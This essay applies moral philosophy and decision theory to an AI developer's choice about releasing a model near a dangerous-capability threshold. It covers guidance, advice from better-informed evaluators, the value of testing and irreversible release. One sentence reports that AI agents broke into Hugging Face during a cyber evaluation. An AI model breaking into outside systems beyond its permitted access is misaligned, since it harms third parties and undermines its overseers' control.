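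Whiting's reply seems right, and it helps with guidance by proxy, where a person acts on a sign of what makes an act right rather than on the thing itself. In his example, Marcie sees from Sherman's symptoms that he needs medicine to survive and gives it to him. An objectivist will say his need makes this right and the symptoms only reveal the need. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way doubt that acting on such a sign counts as acting because of the fact behind it, since someone who buys matches because the old ones are spent doesn't thereby buy them because the wood burned. Whiting finds this too restrictive. He thinks Marcie is guided if she responds to the symptoms as evidence of what she ought to do and is sensitive to how good that evidence is.

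Without guidance by proxy, thresholds could hardly guide anyone, because nobody observes a capability directly, and managers see test scores and reports. Fox himself allows some indirect guidance. If a Kantian does something because a reliable informant told him that Kantianism requires it, without explaining why, Fox is inclined to say that Kantianism has guided him, perhaps to a lesser degree. A company would be in a similar position if it withheld a model because a trusted government laboratory had found it to be above the threshold but couldn't disclose the details.

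The wishful managers who release a harmless model, by contrast, are right only by luck, since they would have released a dangerous one too. They succeed in Smith's extended sense but not on Fox's account. Fox's account is better for judging a developer, because those managers could not be trusted with the next model.

So Fox hasn't shown that objectivism rules out guidance. Other perspectivists, including Errol Lord, rely on a stronger premise, that someone ought to do something only if she is able to do it for the reasons that make it what she ought to do. If she doesn't know those reasons, she can't act on them. Way and Whiting (2016), in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, answer that "able" is ambiguous. A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve there and then. Objectivists can accept that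 "ought" requires the general ability to act for the right reasons, but the perspectivists' argument needs it to require the specific ability.

Lord defends the stronger requirement by arguing that if people ought to do something, they must be able to do it in a way that earns them credit. Way and Whiting give a counterexample. A doctor knows that drug A would cure her dying patient and that drug B would only relieve his suffering. She is unable to give drug A, but has no way of knowing this. If nobody ought to do the impossible, she ought to give drug B. But she would deserve no credit for giving it, because as far as she can tell she would be passing up a cure. A perspectivist might answer that she ought to *try* to give drug A. Way and Whiting reply that something might prevent her even from trying. That makes the case rather contrived, but still possible.

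Their distinction between general and specific abilities also applies to thresholds. A developer whose tests are unfinished, as OpenAI's were for Astra in August 2026, has the general ability to apply its threshold and lacks only the specific one. If nobody could say what would count as crossing the threshold for any model, the developer would lack both.

### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

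An older defence of standards that people can't apply is that they don't need to be applicable. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) distinguishes an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. He was defending the view that an act is right if no alternative would produce more good. The Polish translation of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), sets out the objections he had in mind. One is that someone who stops to compare the consequences of rescuing a drowning man has in effect decided to let him drown. A more serious one is that calculating is itself an act, so someone choosing between A and B can also choose C, to calculate which is better, and then D, to consider whether calculating is worthwhile, and so on without end.

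Utilitarians usually replied that people should rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping promises and helping those in distress. Their critics answered that a person must still decide in each case whether to follow the rule or examine the case on its merits, so the regress returns. Bales thinks this exchange rests on a misunderstanding, because the difficulties are with a way of deliberating, and act-utilitarianism could correctly describe what makes acts right even if nobody should deliberate by it. Similarly, the best move in chess is the one that leads to the best result against perfect play, but no human player can choose moves by working that out. Players use other methods, and the criterion explains what makes those methods good or bad.

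Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, defends consequentialism against the related charge that it defeats itself because people who try to live up to morality may become alienated from their own commitments. He argues that the problem disappears once we properly understand how consequentialist theories are structured. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classifies Railton's view as one that separates the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure.

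This defence works less well for a capability threshold than for a moral theory. If act-utilitarianism is true, it is true whether or not anyone can use it. But a company writes a threshold to settle what to do with its models, so a threshold that doesn't help with this partly fails its purpose, even if it marks the danger in exactly the right place. Rosenqvist describes a view that fits this case well, on which failing to guide action doesn't make a theory false but does make it less useful or important, and so worse in one respect. He compares Newton's law of gravitation, which is false but still good in some respects because it is so useful. A threshold that nobody can apply may be accurate, but it lacks this usefulness.

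### Smith's two levels

Smith considers three responses to the fact that people often can't use moral principles. The pragmatic response treats usability as a test of whether a principle is correct. The austere response is that a principle's unusability is, in her words, "a defect in us, not a defect in the theory". The hybrid response keeps the principle as the standard of right and wrong and adds decision guides that people can use.

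She prefers the austere response when people are mistaken about the facts, because they can still use a principle in the core sense. The managers who wrongly thought their model was harmless could still act on their standard as they understood it. People who are uncertain about the facts can't do that, so she adopts the hybrid response for them.

One decision guide won't do, since any single guide will be unusable by someone. A person can't maximise expected value, for example, if she has no idea of the probabilities. Smith's solution is a ranked series. The first guide is the governing principle itself, the next is to choose the option with the highest expected moral value, and the series continues down to a last guide that allows every option. Each person should follow the highest guide that she can use. Smith doesn't claim to be able to complete the list, but a short, invented version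 for the company might be:

1. Do not release a model above the threshold.
2. Choose the option with the highest expected value.
3. Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
4. Choose any option.

The managers can't use the first guide, but they have a probability and a set of payoffs, so they can use the second, which selects heavy safeguards. If the model later proves to be above the threshold, Smith can say that releasing it was objectively wrong but subjectively right. If the managers had the payoffs but no probability, they would fall back on the third guide and withhold the model.

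The last guide is troubling in this setting because a company that knew almost nothing about its model could release it however it liked, and so could gain freedom by testing less. Smith needs a permissive last guide because she wants everyone to have some guide to follow, however little they know. A safety framework can meet the same need by ending with "withhold the model", since a company can always do that.

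Graham's main objection is that people may also be uncertain how to rank the guides. Smith anticipates this and supplies precepts for ranking the guides, maxims for ranking the precepts, and so on without end. A person gets her answer at the first level where she is no longer uncertain, and Smith concedes that someone who is uncertain at every level gets no answer. Smith expects such people to be rare, but Graham suspects that uncertainty grows as the questions become more abstract. Graham's view seems more likely, since few people who are unsure whether to maximise expected value would feel surer about the standard for ranking precepts.

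A company can end this regress in a way that a moral agent can't, because its board can adopt a ranking of the guides and publish it. The ranking may be bad, and outsiders can criticise it, but the managers will know which guide to use when they have to decide.

Graham also rejects the requirement of full belief. Suppose you know only that pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more good than doing nothing and a 50% chance of making no difference. You can surely use the principle "do the most good" to decide to press it, without fully believing that pressing it will do more good. Graham concludes that, with a better definition of usability, people could use objective principles under uncertainty and wouldn't need Smith's extra guides.

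The example does show that Smith's definition is too strict, but pressing the button can't turn out worse than leaving it alone. None of the company's options has that advantage, so the managers have to weigh the chance that the model is harmless against the chance that it is dangerous. Graham could apply his view that conscientious people try to avoid wrongdoing in proportion to how wrong it is. But the managers would then rely on a method for handling uncertainty as well as a standard of rightness, which is very close to what Smith proposed.

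Rosenqvist objects to her reason for wanting usable guides. She thinks a theory people can't use deprives them of autonomy, the ability to make decisions that accord with their values. He replies that few people's values match any moral theory, so being unable to use utilitarianism doesn't stop them from acting on their values. His reply is weaker when applied to a developer that has publicly adopted a threshold as its own standard, because if it can't use the threshold, it can't do what it said it intends to do.

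### What a threshold can do without a verdict

A threshold can set the goal even when it can't settle whether to release a particular model. The managers know that they are trying to keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, and not, say, to avoid bad publicity. So they have reason to replace a test that would let dangerous models through, even if every release so far has gone well.

A standard that cannot yet be applied can also determine which tests to run. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help to novices, so a developer following it has reason to recruit novices and compare those who use the model with those who have only the tools of 2021. An expert's opinion of the model's answers would be weaker evidence. But a threshold must be at least partly defined to guide testing. Anthropic once named higher safety levels without defining them, and no one could have used those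 levels to choose an experiment.

Finally, a developer can attach a default to the threshold, such as a precautionary designation for any model the tests haven't cleared. The managers can follow this default without knowing what the model can do, provided the company has decided how much evidence it needs to rule out that a model has reached the threshold. The default is a decision guide in Smith's sense, and the threshold remains the standard for judging it. If later evidence showed that a model had been below the threshold all along, the company would have reason to lift the restrictions, even though it was right to impose them.

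Whether the standard can guide a company depends largely on what the company does by default with models it can't clear. It could withhold them or release them with heavy safeguards, and for release decisions the second default is better. The instruction "do not release a model above the threshold" favours withholding, because releasing uncleared models would sometimes violate it. A ban on releasing dangerous models *with only basic safeguards* would allow either default, which is a good reason to write the criterion that way.

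## Better-informed advice and evidence still to come

An evidence-relative criterion, such as OpenAI's test of confidence in the safeguards, is incomplete unless it specifies whose evidence counts and as of what time. Perspectivists disagree about both, and the disagreement matters most when someone else knows more than the decision-maker.

### Whose evidence, and when

In the release case, the evidence the company has supports a 10% probability that the model is above the threshold. An outside evaluator may hold results that it hasn't shared. The company could get more evidence by paying for the extra test and waiting for the result. Some evidence doesn't exist yet, such as a record of what attackers manage to do with the model after its release. A criterion that counted all this evidence would be almost as hard to apply as one that depended on the facts.

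Even the evidence a person already has is hard to define. McHugh and Way (2017), in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, list several candidates, including what she knows, what she is in a position to know and what she reasonably believes. Kiesewetter counts a fact as available to a person if she would take it into account when using her rational capacities properly. On this definition, a manager who reads an alarming test result and dismisses it as inconvenient still has that evidence, while one who never received the result doesn't, though she may be at fault for not asking.

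Two cases from McHugh and Way support leaving out evidence that a person can't access. A doctor with irrefutable evidence that a drug will cure her patient ought to believe that it will. In the second case the facts are the same, but the doctor can't access some of the evidence and the rest is inconclusive. It seems that she should suspend judgement, even though the drug will cure her patient. Likewise, the company shouldn't conclude that its model is dangerous if the only proof is in a laboratory it can't access.

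### The problem of advice

Suppose Jill, the doctor choosing between the safe drug A and a gamble on drug B or C, has a colleague, Jack, who knows that drug B is the cure. She asks what she ought to do, and he answers, "You ought to give drug B." No other advice would be as good. But on the evidence Jill has when he speaks, she ought to give drug A, so perspectivism seems to imply that Jack's advice is false. Philosophers call this the problem of advice. Objectivists don't face it, because they think Jill wanted to know which drug was in fact best, and Jack told her.

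The company can be in the same position. Suppose an outside evaluator's laboratory studies have established that the model is above the threshold. Withholding it is then the best option, since releasing it with heavy safeguards would lose five units, and the evaluator tells the managers that they ought to withhold it. But the managers haven't seen the studies, and on their own evidence they ought to release the model with heavy safeguards.

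A perspectivist could say that Jack and Jill use "ought" in different senses, each relative to their own evidence. Kiesewetter replies, following Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, that they would then be talking past each other. If Jill had already concluded that she ought to give drug A, Jack could tell her she was mistaken, and she could agree and take it back. Neither remark would make sense if they were answering different questions. The managers, too, want the evaluator to help with the question they face.

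An older reply is that Jack's advice isn't true when he gives it but becomes true once Jill has heard it. People giving directions sometimes speak this way when they say "You want to go left at the light." Kiesewetter finds this reply unsatisfying because it makes advice a figure of speech. On this account, the answer to Jill's question was, strictly speaking, false.

### Zimmerman's answers

According to Kiesewetter, Zimmerman at first accepted something close to this. In a 2008 book, he held that Jack can be justified in giving the advice, or even obligated to, because giving it is the best thing for him to do given his own evidence. An evaluator could likewise defend its warning as likely to prevent harm. But the managers would rightly expect the warning to be correct as well as useful.

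By 2014 Zimmerman had a different answer, based on reinterpreting Jill's question. Jill is asking about something she will do later. On his reading, she wants to know what she would be obligated to do then if, in the meantime, she and Jack both did everything they ought to do. Jack ought to share what he knows. If he did, Jill would be obligated to give drug B, so his advice is true. Likewise, if the evaluator shared its studies, the company would be obligated to withhold the model, so the evaluator's advice is also true.

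Kiesewetter objects with a case he calls "Jackass", in which Jack knows which drug is the cure but shrugs when Jill asks. Jill knows that if they both behaved as they should, she would end up obligated to give either drug B or drug C. On Zimmerman's reading, she therefore knows that drug A is the wrong answer to her question. But a conscientious doctor with an unhelpful colleague would give drug A. Zimmerman rejected objectivism because it implies that conscientious people can knowingly do wrong, and his own account of advice has the same implication.

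The same is true in the release case. Suppose the evaluator has established which side of the threshold the model is on but refuses to disclose it. If everyone did what they ought to, the company would learn the result and either withhold the model or release it with basic safeguards. But because the evaluator refuses, the company has to decide without knowing the result, and it should still choose heavy safeguards.

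Zimmerman could say that Jill's question means one thing when she asks Jack and another when she thinks it over alone. Kiesewetter finds this implausible because, after Jack shrugs, Jill might well say "It looks like I ought to give drug A, after all", and she wouldn't be changing the subject.

The obvious fix is to leave out Jack's conduct, so that Jill asks what she would be obligated to do later if *she* did what she ought to until then. Kiesewetter welcomes this change but thinks Zimmerman can't justify it. Because Zimmerman holds that even obligations about future acts depend on the agent's present evidence, he has no reason, apart from solving this problem, to read such a complicated meaning into a plain question.

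### Kiesewetter's solution

Kiesewetter starts from the fact that advice comes before the act. In 2011 he proposed that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts, not the evidence she has when someone makes the judgement. Jack can truly say that Jill ought to give drug B, because by the time she gives it he will have told her what he knows. Jack helps to make his advice true by giving it, which Kiesewetter admits seems strange at first. But the proposal fits how people think about their own decisions. If Jill knew that someone in the room could identify the cure, she would say that she didn't yet know what she ought to do, rather than that she ought to give drug A.

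If the evaluator can't get the evidence to the company before it has to act, Kiesewetter's view implies that the company ought to use heavy safeguards, and the evaluator should regretfully agree. If the studies arrive but the managers distrust them for no good reason, the managers ought to withhold the model, because they have the evidence and are failing to use it. If they have good reason for their distrust, they still ought to use heavy safeguards.

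The company can trust the evaluator to varying degrees, and the payoffs in the release case determine how much trust it needs. Withholding has a higher expected value than heavy safeguards only if the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 7/12, or about 58%. Suppose the evaluator warns about 90% of dangerous models but gives no supporting data. For a warning to raise the company's probability from 10% to 58%, the evaluator must warn about no more than 7% of harmless models. If its rate of false warnings is higher, a warning should still worry the managers, but it shouldn't persuade them to withhold the model.

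An evaluator might also keep its studies secret and tell the company to go ahead with heavy safeguards. Kiesewetter would have to call this advice true, since the company will still lack the studies when it acts. He explains that the advice is misleading, because people who say what someone ought to do normally imply that they are relying on the best information they could share with her, and the evaluator is not. Advisers are also supposed to help people achieve what they care about, such as a patient's recovery, and an adviser who conceals the cure fails to do this even if everything he says is true.

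### Evidence that someone ought to have sought

If Jill's obligation depends on the evidence she has when she acts, it isn't clear how research could help her find out which drug she ought to give. She would get a correct answer with or without the research, and could make the question easier by destroying some of her evidence.

Kiesewetter rejects the view that what Jill ought to do depends on the best evidence she could possibly get in time. Suppose she spends the night searching medical journals, as she has every reason to do, and finds nothing. A former colleague discovered the answer a few days ago, but she has no reason to call him. On the view Kiesewetter rejects, she ought to give drug B, even though she could do everything her evidence supported and never be in a position to give it responsibly.

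He instead counts the evidence she would have by then if she looked for evidence as she ought to from now on. Suppose the company plans a release for Friday, has good reason to ask the evaluator for its studies before then, and would get them if it asked. Then it is already true on Monday that the company ought to withhold the model on Friday. If an unknown laboratory has made the same discovery, but nobody had reason to contact it, its results don't affect the company's obligation.

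On this view, whether a person ought to do a particular act can change over time. Suppose Jill ought to spend the evening on research, which would show her that drug B is the cure. Her obligation that evening is to give drug B the next afternoon. But she goes to bed instead, and by morning it is too late to find the answer, so from then on she ought to give drug A. Kiesewetter avoids a regress about how much she ought to search, because whether she ought to look for evidence now depends only on the evidence she has now.

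Heavy safeguards may be the right choice for a company that reaches its deadline without ever asking for the evaluator's studies. But it should have asked for them, even if the model later proves harmless. Unlike Jill, whose deadline is set by her patient's disease, a company usually chooses its own release date. If it can postpone the release and ask for the studies, it can't use lack of time as an excuse.

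Kiesewetter's account is the most useful of these for writing a release criterion. It includes results that the company has reason to ask for and excludes those that nobody could reasonably expect the company to find. A framework could apply this account by requiring managers to ask named evaluators for their results before a decision, and to record any refusal.

### Hindsight and blame

Suppose the company did everything it should to gather evidence and released the model with heavy safeguards on Monday. On Thursday a new study shows that the model is above the threshold. On Kiesewetter's view, Monday's decision was still right, because the study wasn't available then, but the company now ought to withdraw the model. If the study had arrived on Sunday, it would have shown that the plan to release was mistaken. So new evidence can correct a plan only if it arrives before the company acts.

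An objectivist would call Monday's release wrong but blameless. McHugh and Way note that objectivists draw this distinction for beliefs as well as acts. Both sides can therefore excuse the managers, and both want them to withdraw the model on Thursday. But if the company published the weights on Monday, it can't withdraw the model, so being allowed to correct the decision later is much less useful.

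If the company's "ought" refers to different evidence on different days, it may seem odd that the company can learn anything from Thursday's study. Schneider (2026), in *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge*, raises this problem for the view that a reason to do something is evidence that one ought to do it. New evidence can revise an earlier conclusion only if both bear on the same question, and here the question of what one ought to do seems to have changed. Schneider considers a reply that works for perspectivists who don't hold that view. All the evidence bears on the same factual question, in this case whether the model is above the threshold, and at each stage one can ask what the current answer implies about what to do. A developer should therefore record its estimate of the danger separately from its decision, because later reviewers would have no estimate to update if the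 entry read only "approved for release".

Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a past decision was right. In the release case, basic safeguards turn out well nine times in ten and then earn more than heavy safeguards would have. A board that judged managers by results alone would usually reward those who took the risk of basic safeguards. In the tenth case, it would blame managers for a loss of five units after they had chosen heavy safeguards, although that was the best choice given their evidence.

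A bad outcome is still a reason to investigate. Investigators may find that someone ignored a warning or that nobody asked the evaluator for its studies, and either would be a failure even if the model had turned out to be below the threshold. A series of outcomes can also show that a company's estimates are unreliable. If a company gave each of its models a 10% chance of being above the threshold and a third of them later proved to be, its method would be at fault, and managers who kept relying on it would deserve blame.

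### Counting a test before it has run

The extra test in the release case flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models with the same evidence as this one, about 100 would be above the threshold, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 harmless ones, so a third of the 270 flagged models would be dangerous. Of the 730 models it didn't flag, 10 would be dangerous, or 1.4%.

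| Test result | Chance of this result | Probability that the model is above the threshold | Expected value of basic safeguards | Expected value of heavy safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 27% | 33% | −60 | +3.0 |
| No flag | 73% | 1.4% | +7.1 | +6.8 |

The test will probably find nothing, and basic safeguards would then be the best option, but that doesn't justify releasing the model with basic safeguards today. There is a 27% chance that the test raises a flag, in which case basic safeguards would have an expected value of −60. Averaged over both results, their expected value is −11, the same as without the test.

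The probability of danger behaves in the same way. The managers can expect the test to reassure them, because a clean result is more likely than a flag. But a clean result would lower the probability by less than nine percentage points, while a flag would raise it by more than 23. Weighted by their chances, the two changes cancel out, so the average probability after the test is still 10%. If the managers expected that average to be 5%, they would have no basis for calling the probability 10% now.

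The same applies to a test that the evaluator has already run, if the company knows nothing about the result. But the managers can sometimes learn from the evaluator's behaviour. If the evaluator always reports a flag within a day, a week without a report is good evidence that there was no flag.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated the general principle in 1984 and called it reflection. If someone supposes that she will later assign a claim probability *r*, then on that supposition she should assign it probability *r* now. Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection* that her present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she may have later, each weighted by how likely she is to have it.

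Van Fraassen defended the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose a manager puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 10% today and is certain that she will put it at 5% tomorrow. She should be willing to pay $10 today for a ticket worth $100 if the model is dangerous, and to sell it tomorrow for $5. She would then lose $5 whether or not the model is dangerous.

But the principle holds only under certain restrictions, and Spohn (2023) describes this as well known. Briggs borrows an example from David Christensen in which you know you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% confident now that you can fly, which is absurd. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens.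 Briggs restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will respond to true evidence in the right way. Expecting to be irrational could make someone lose money on such bets, but Briggs regards this self-doubt as a less serious fault than holding inconsistent beliefs.

Managers who expect pressure before a launch to make them read an ambiguous result as a clean one have reason to doubt their later judgment. They shouldn't be more confident today just because they expect to feel confident then. They would do better to write down, before the test runs, that a flag will mean 33% and a clean result 1.4%.

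## When waiting for more evidence is worth its cost

The company in the release case can run the extra test before choosing among its three options. It should do so if the expected value of testing first, minus the value lost to the test and the delay, exceeds the 5.8 units it can expect today from releasing the model with heavy safeguards.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that someone who can learn more before making a decision, without giving anything up to do so, should expect to do at least as well as if she had decided at once. She should expect to do better if what she learns might change her choice for the better.

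In the release case, for example, the company will still have all three options whatever the test finds. If the model is flagged, the company can pick the best option for flagged models, which is at least as good for them as heavy safeguards. If the result is clean, it can pick the best option for unflagged models. Every model is either flagged or unflagged, so choosing separately for each group can't do worse overall than making one choice for both.

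In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximise total income could impose one tax regime on all fifty American states, or give each state the regime that maximises that state's income. The second policy produces at least as much income in every state, and so at least as much in total.

In symbols, let P(e) be the probability of a test result e, and EV(a | e) the expected value of option a given that result:

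- Decide now: max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EV(a | e) ]
- Test first: Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EV(a | e) ]

The first line is the maximum of an average, and the second is the average of the maxima. Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof relies only on the fact that the first can never exceed the second.

The theorem concerns expected value, so the evidence may still mislead. It relies on several assumptions. Gathering the evidence must not use up time, money or anything else of value, or close off opportunities. Looking at it must not change the payoffs or the facts they depend on. The person must maximise expected value and be certain that, after seeing the evidence, she will still do so and will revise her probabilities correctly. She must learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive answers. Good also assumed that she learns the answer for certain, but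 *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the proof to evidence that only makes her more or less confident.

### What the extra test is worth

If the company could learn for certain which side of the threshold the model was on, it would release a harmless model with basic safeguards and withhold a dangerous one. The expected value would be 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 0 = 9.0, so certainty is worth 3.2 units. Of this, 2.7 units come from lifting restrictions on a harmless model. Only 0.5 comes from withholding a dangerous one, because heavy safeguards already prevent most of the harm.

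With the actual test, the company would keep heavy safeguards after a flag (worth 3.0) and switch to basic ones after a clean result (worth 7.12). The expected value of testing first is 0.27 × 3.0 + 0.73 × 7.12 = 6.01, so the test is worth only 0.21 units.

The test gains only 0.21 units per model, even though it catches nine dangerous models in ten. Among 1,000 models like this one, clean results let the company lift restrictions on 720 harmless models, for a gain of three units each, or 2,160 in total. But the company also lifts them on the 10 dangerous models that the test missed. The loss from each of those is 195 units greater than it would have been behind heavy safeguards, or 1,950 in total. That leaves a gain of 210 units across the 1,000 models.

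The company would therefore benefit more from a test that missed fewer dangerous models than from one that raised fewer false alarms. Halving the share of dangerous models the test misses, from 10% to 5%, would raise its value to 1.19 units, while halving the share of harmless models it flags, from 20% to 10%, would raise it only to 0.48. A test that caught fewer than about 89% of dangerous models would have no value in this case, because the company would keep heavy safeguards whatever the result.

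Delay can easily lose the company more than 0.21 units. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, until a newer model replaces this one, and any wait shortens that year. The company should then wait at most 13 days for the test. It could justify waiting about 130 days for certainty. A laboratory trial with novices may take months, so it would have to come fairly close to certainty to justify holding the model back until it finished.

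These numbers depend heavily on the company having good safeguards. If its only options were basic safeguards and withholding, it would withhold the model today and gain nothing. Testing first would let it release the models that tested clean, which is worth 5.2 units, and it would lose nothing by waiting because it wasn't going to release the model anyway. Safeguards and evidence partly substitute for each other, so a developer with weak safeguards has the most to gain from waiting for a test.

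### When free evidence can make things worse

Good's theorem applies only if the managers are certain that they will respond correctly to what they learn. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that without this certainty, rationality can require someone to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the managers foresee that they will sometimes explain away a flag and release the model with basic safeguards. Each time, the expected value would be −60 instead of +3. Because the test is worth so little, the company would be better off never running it if the managers explained away more than one flag in 81.

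Writing down beforehand what each result will mean reduces this danger, and managers can go further by binding themselves to act on what they wrote. Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle than Good's, that a rational person will make her action depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. She needn't learn the answer, since she could, for example, program a computer to bet according to a fact she never finds out. Similarly, a company could arrange before the test that a flag will keep heavy safeguards in place, and give an outsider the power to enforce this.

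Ahmed and Salow also question whether people always know exactly what they have learned. A glance at an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions might tell you where the hand is only to within one position. If it is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you would bet that the position is even and lose. You would lose wherever the hand was. If a bet on odd or even cost 60 cents and paid a dollar, you would do better not to look, because you would then decline the bet. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work like this, but a test that records either a flag or a clean result avoids the problem.

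Gathering evidence can also change the situation. In one of Schwarz's cases, you want to read a crime novel for the suspense, and finding out who the villain is would spoil it. Tests of dangerous capabilities can do more serious damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, as METR described in its investigation the following month. The risk of such an incident is a reason against running a test, even if the test costs no money and doesn't delay the release.

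Risk aversion can make someone refuse free evidence, even when she would interpret it perfectly. Evidence sometimes leads people to choose an act that turns out worse than the one they would have chosen without it. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that for a risk-averse person, the possible gains from looking don't always make up for this risk.

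*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes the theory that Buchak developed. An option's value is its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of getting at least that much. If the weight is the probability itself, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person gives improvements less weight, for example by squaring the probability, so that a 90% chance counts as 0.81. With that weighting, releasing the model with heavy safeguards is worth −5 + 0.81 × 12 = 4.72.

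Suppose a cautious company is offered the better test, which misses only 5% of dangerous models, for free. After a clean result, it would prefer basic safeguards (7.1) to heavy ones (6.8). After a flag, it would keep heavy safeguards. But before the test, it values this whole plan at:

−200 + 0.995² × 195 + 0.90² × 12 + 0.72² × 3 = 4.33

This is less than 4.72, so the cautious company would rather not run the test, although the test is worth 1.19 units to a company that maximises expected value. The cautious company foresees that a clean result would change its preferences. Today it has only a 72% chance of gaining the three extra units from lifting restrictions, so it gives those units about half their full weight. After a clean result, the chance would be over 99%, and it would give them almost full weight.

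Ahmed and Salow think it is still an open question whether this kind of caution is rational. It fits a common pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people would rather have $1,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,000, an 89% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. No one who maximises expected value can have both preferences, however she values money. Critics object that someone with such preferences would pay a bookmaker to withhold information from her.

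Rather than refuse the test, even a cautious company would do better to run it and commit to keeping heavy safeguards whatever the result. The test would then do no harm, and the decision would be much easier to justify to the people the model might hurt.

Imprecise probabilities create a similar difficulty. A company with too little evidence to settle on a single probability may use a range instead. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that someone who uses a range may be willing to pay to avoid free evidence. One cause is dilation, in which new information widens the range. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that ignoring such information can be better, even when it is relevant.

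Suppose an evaluator runs a perfect test on a company's model and reports the result as a single letter, X or Y. One letter means "above the threshold" and the other means "below", but the company doesn't know which is which. It has so little to go on that it puts the chance that X means "above" anywhere between 5% and 95%. Before reading the letter, the company put the probability of danger at exactly 10%. After reading it, the probability could be anywhere from 0.6% to 68%, whichever letter it was.

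Suppose the company judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range. Releasing with heavy safeguards then scores −1.1, so the company withholds the model and gets nothing. If it hadn't read the letter, it would have released the model with heavy safeguards and expected 5.8 units. It would therefore give up as much as 5.8 units to avoid reading the letter.

A real company would ask the evaluator what the letter meant. The example also depends on a very pessimistic decision rule. A more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best for some probability in the range, would let the company keep heavy safeguards after reading the letter. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, similarly prefer theories that only permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to avoid it.

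### Irreversible choices

So far the company has made one final decision, before or after the test. Often it can change its mind later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) studied decisions that can't be reversed, such as developing a natural area that nobody could restore. They found that a planner who expects to learn more should be less willing to take an irreversible step than one who treats today's estimates as final. The gain from keeping the choice open is called option value.

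In the release case, suppose the payoffs are split equally between two periods and the company learns the truth after the first. A company that is still free to choose then gets half of 9.0, or 4.5, in the second period.

| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with heavy safeguards, reversibly | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Release with heavy safeguards, irrevocably | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
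| Withhold and wait | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Release with basic safeguards, reversibly | −5.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |

Being able to reverse the release is worth 1.6 units. The company has to weigh the loss of that option against its other losses, and here even an irrevocable release does better than waiting, because keeping a probably harmless model off the market for the first period loses the company 2.9 units.

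A company that expects to learn nothing should withhold the model only if the probability of danger is above 58%. A company that expects to learn the truth halfway through should prefer waiting to an irrevocable release once that probability exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If the release is reversible, the threshold stays at 58%, because the company can still use what it learns after releasing the model.

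This result has limits. Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that when people can choose how far to commit themselves, the prospect of learning more can lead them to commit either less or more. Which they do depends on how the value of a little more commitment varies with their later beliefs. For example, a company can't recover money spent on a monitoring system, but it may have more reason to spend it if it expects to learn that its model is dangerous, because the system would let it respond. So the company should avoid only the irreversible steps that would leave it unable to use what it learns.

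### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model is close to the reversible release in the table, because the company can change the restrictions when results arrive. The company can run the test while customers use the model, so it doesn't have to decide whether 0.21 units is worth a 13-day delay.

The company can't undo harm that has already happened, though, and customers who have built products on a model will resist losing it. Neither problem changes the result much in this example, because most of the option value comes from being able to lift restrictions on a harmless model. If all five units of harm from a dangerous model came in the first period, or if the company never managed to withdraw it, the total would fall only from 7.4 to 7.15. Withdrawing a dangerous model would matter much more if heavy safeguards worked less well than the engineers believed.

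A developer that publishes the weights gives up its filters and the power to withdraw the model, so publishing is closer to an irrevocable release with basic safeguards, which has an expected value of −11. If publishing had the same benefits as hosting the model with basic safeguards, publishing immediately would have a higher expected value than a reversible release with heavy safeguards only if the probability of danger were below about 0.75%.

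A clean result from the original test lowers that probability to 1.4%. This is just low enough to justify releasing a hosted model with basic safeguards, but nearly twice the limit for publishing the weights. Open weights may bring benefits of their own, such as letting outside researchers study the model, and a large enough benefit would raise the limit.

### Evidence that only release can produce

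In the two-period example, the company learns the truth whether or not it releases the model. But some evidence comes only from release, because laboratory tests can't fully reveal what millions of users will try, which combinations of tools they will build around the model, or how quickly attackers will get past a new filter. If the company could learn the truth only by releasing the model, waiting would be worth 2.9 units instead of 4.5, because the company would know no more in the second period than in the first. A reversible release would still be worth 7.4.

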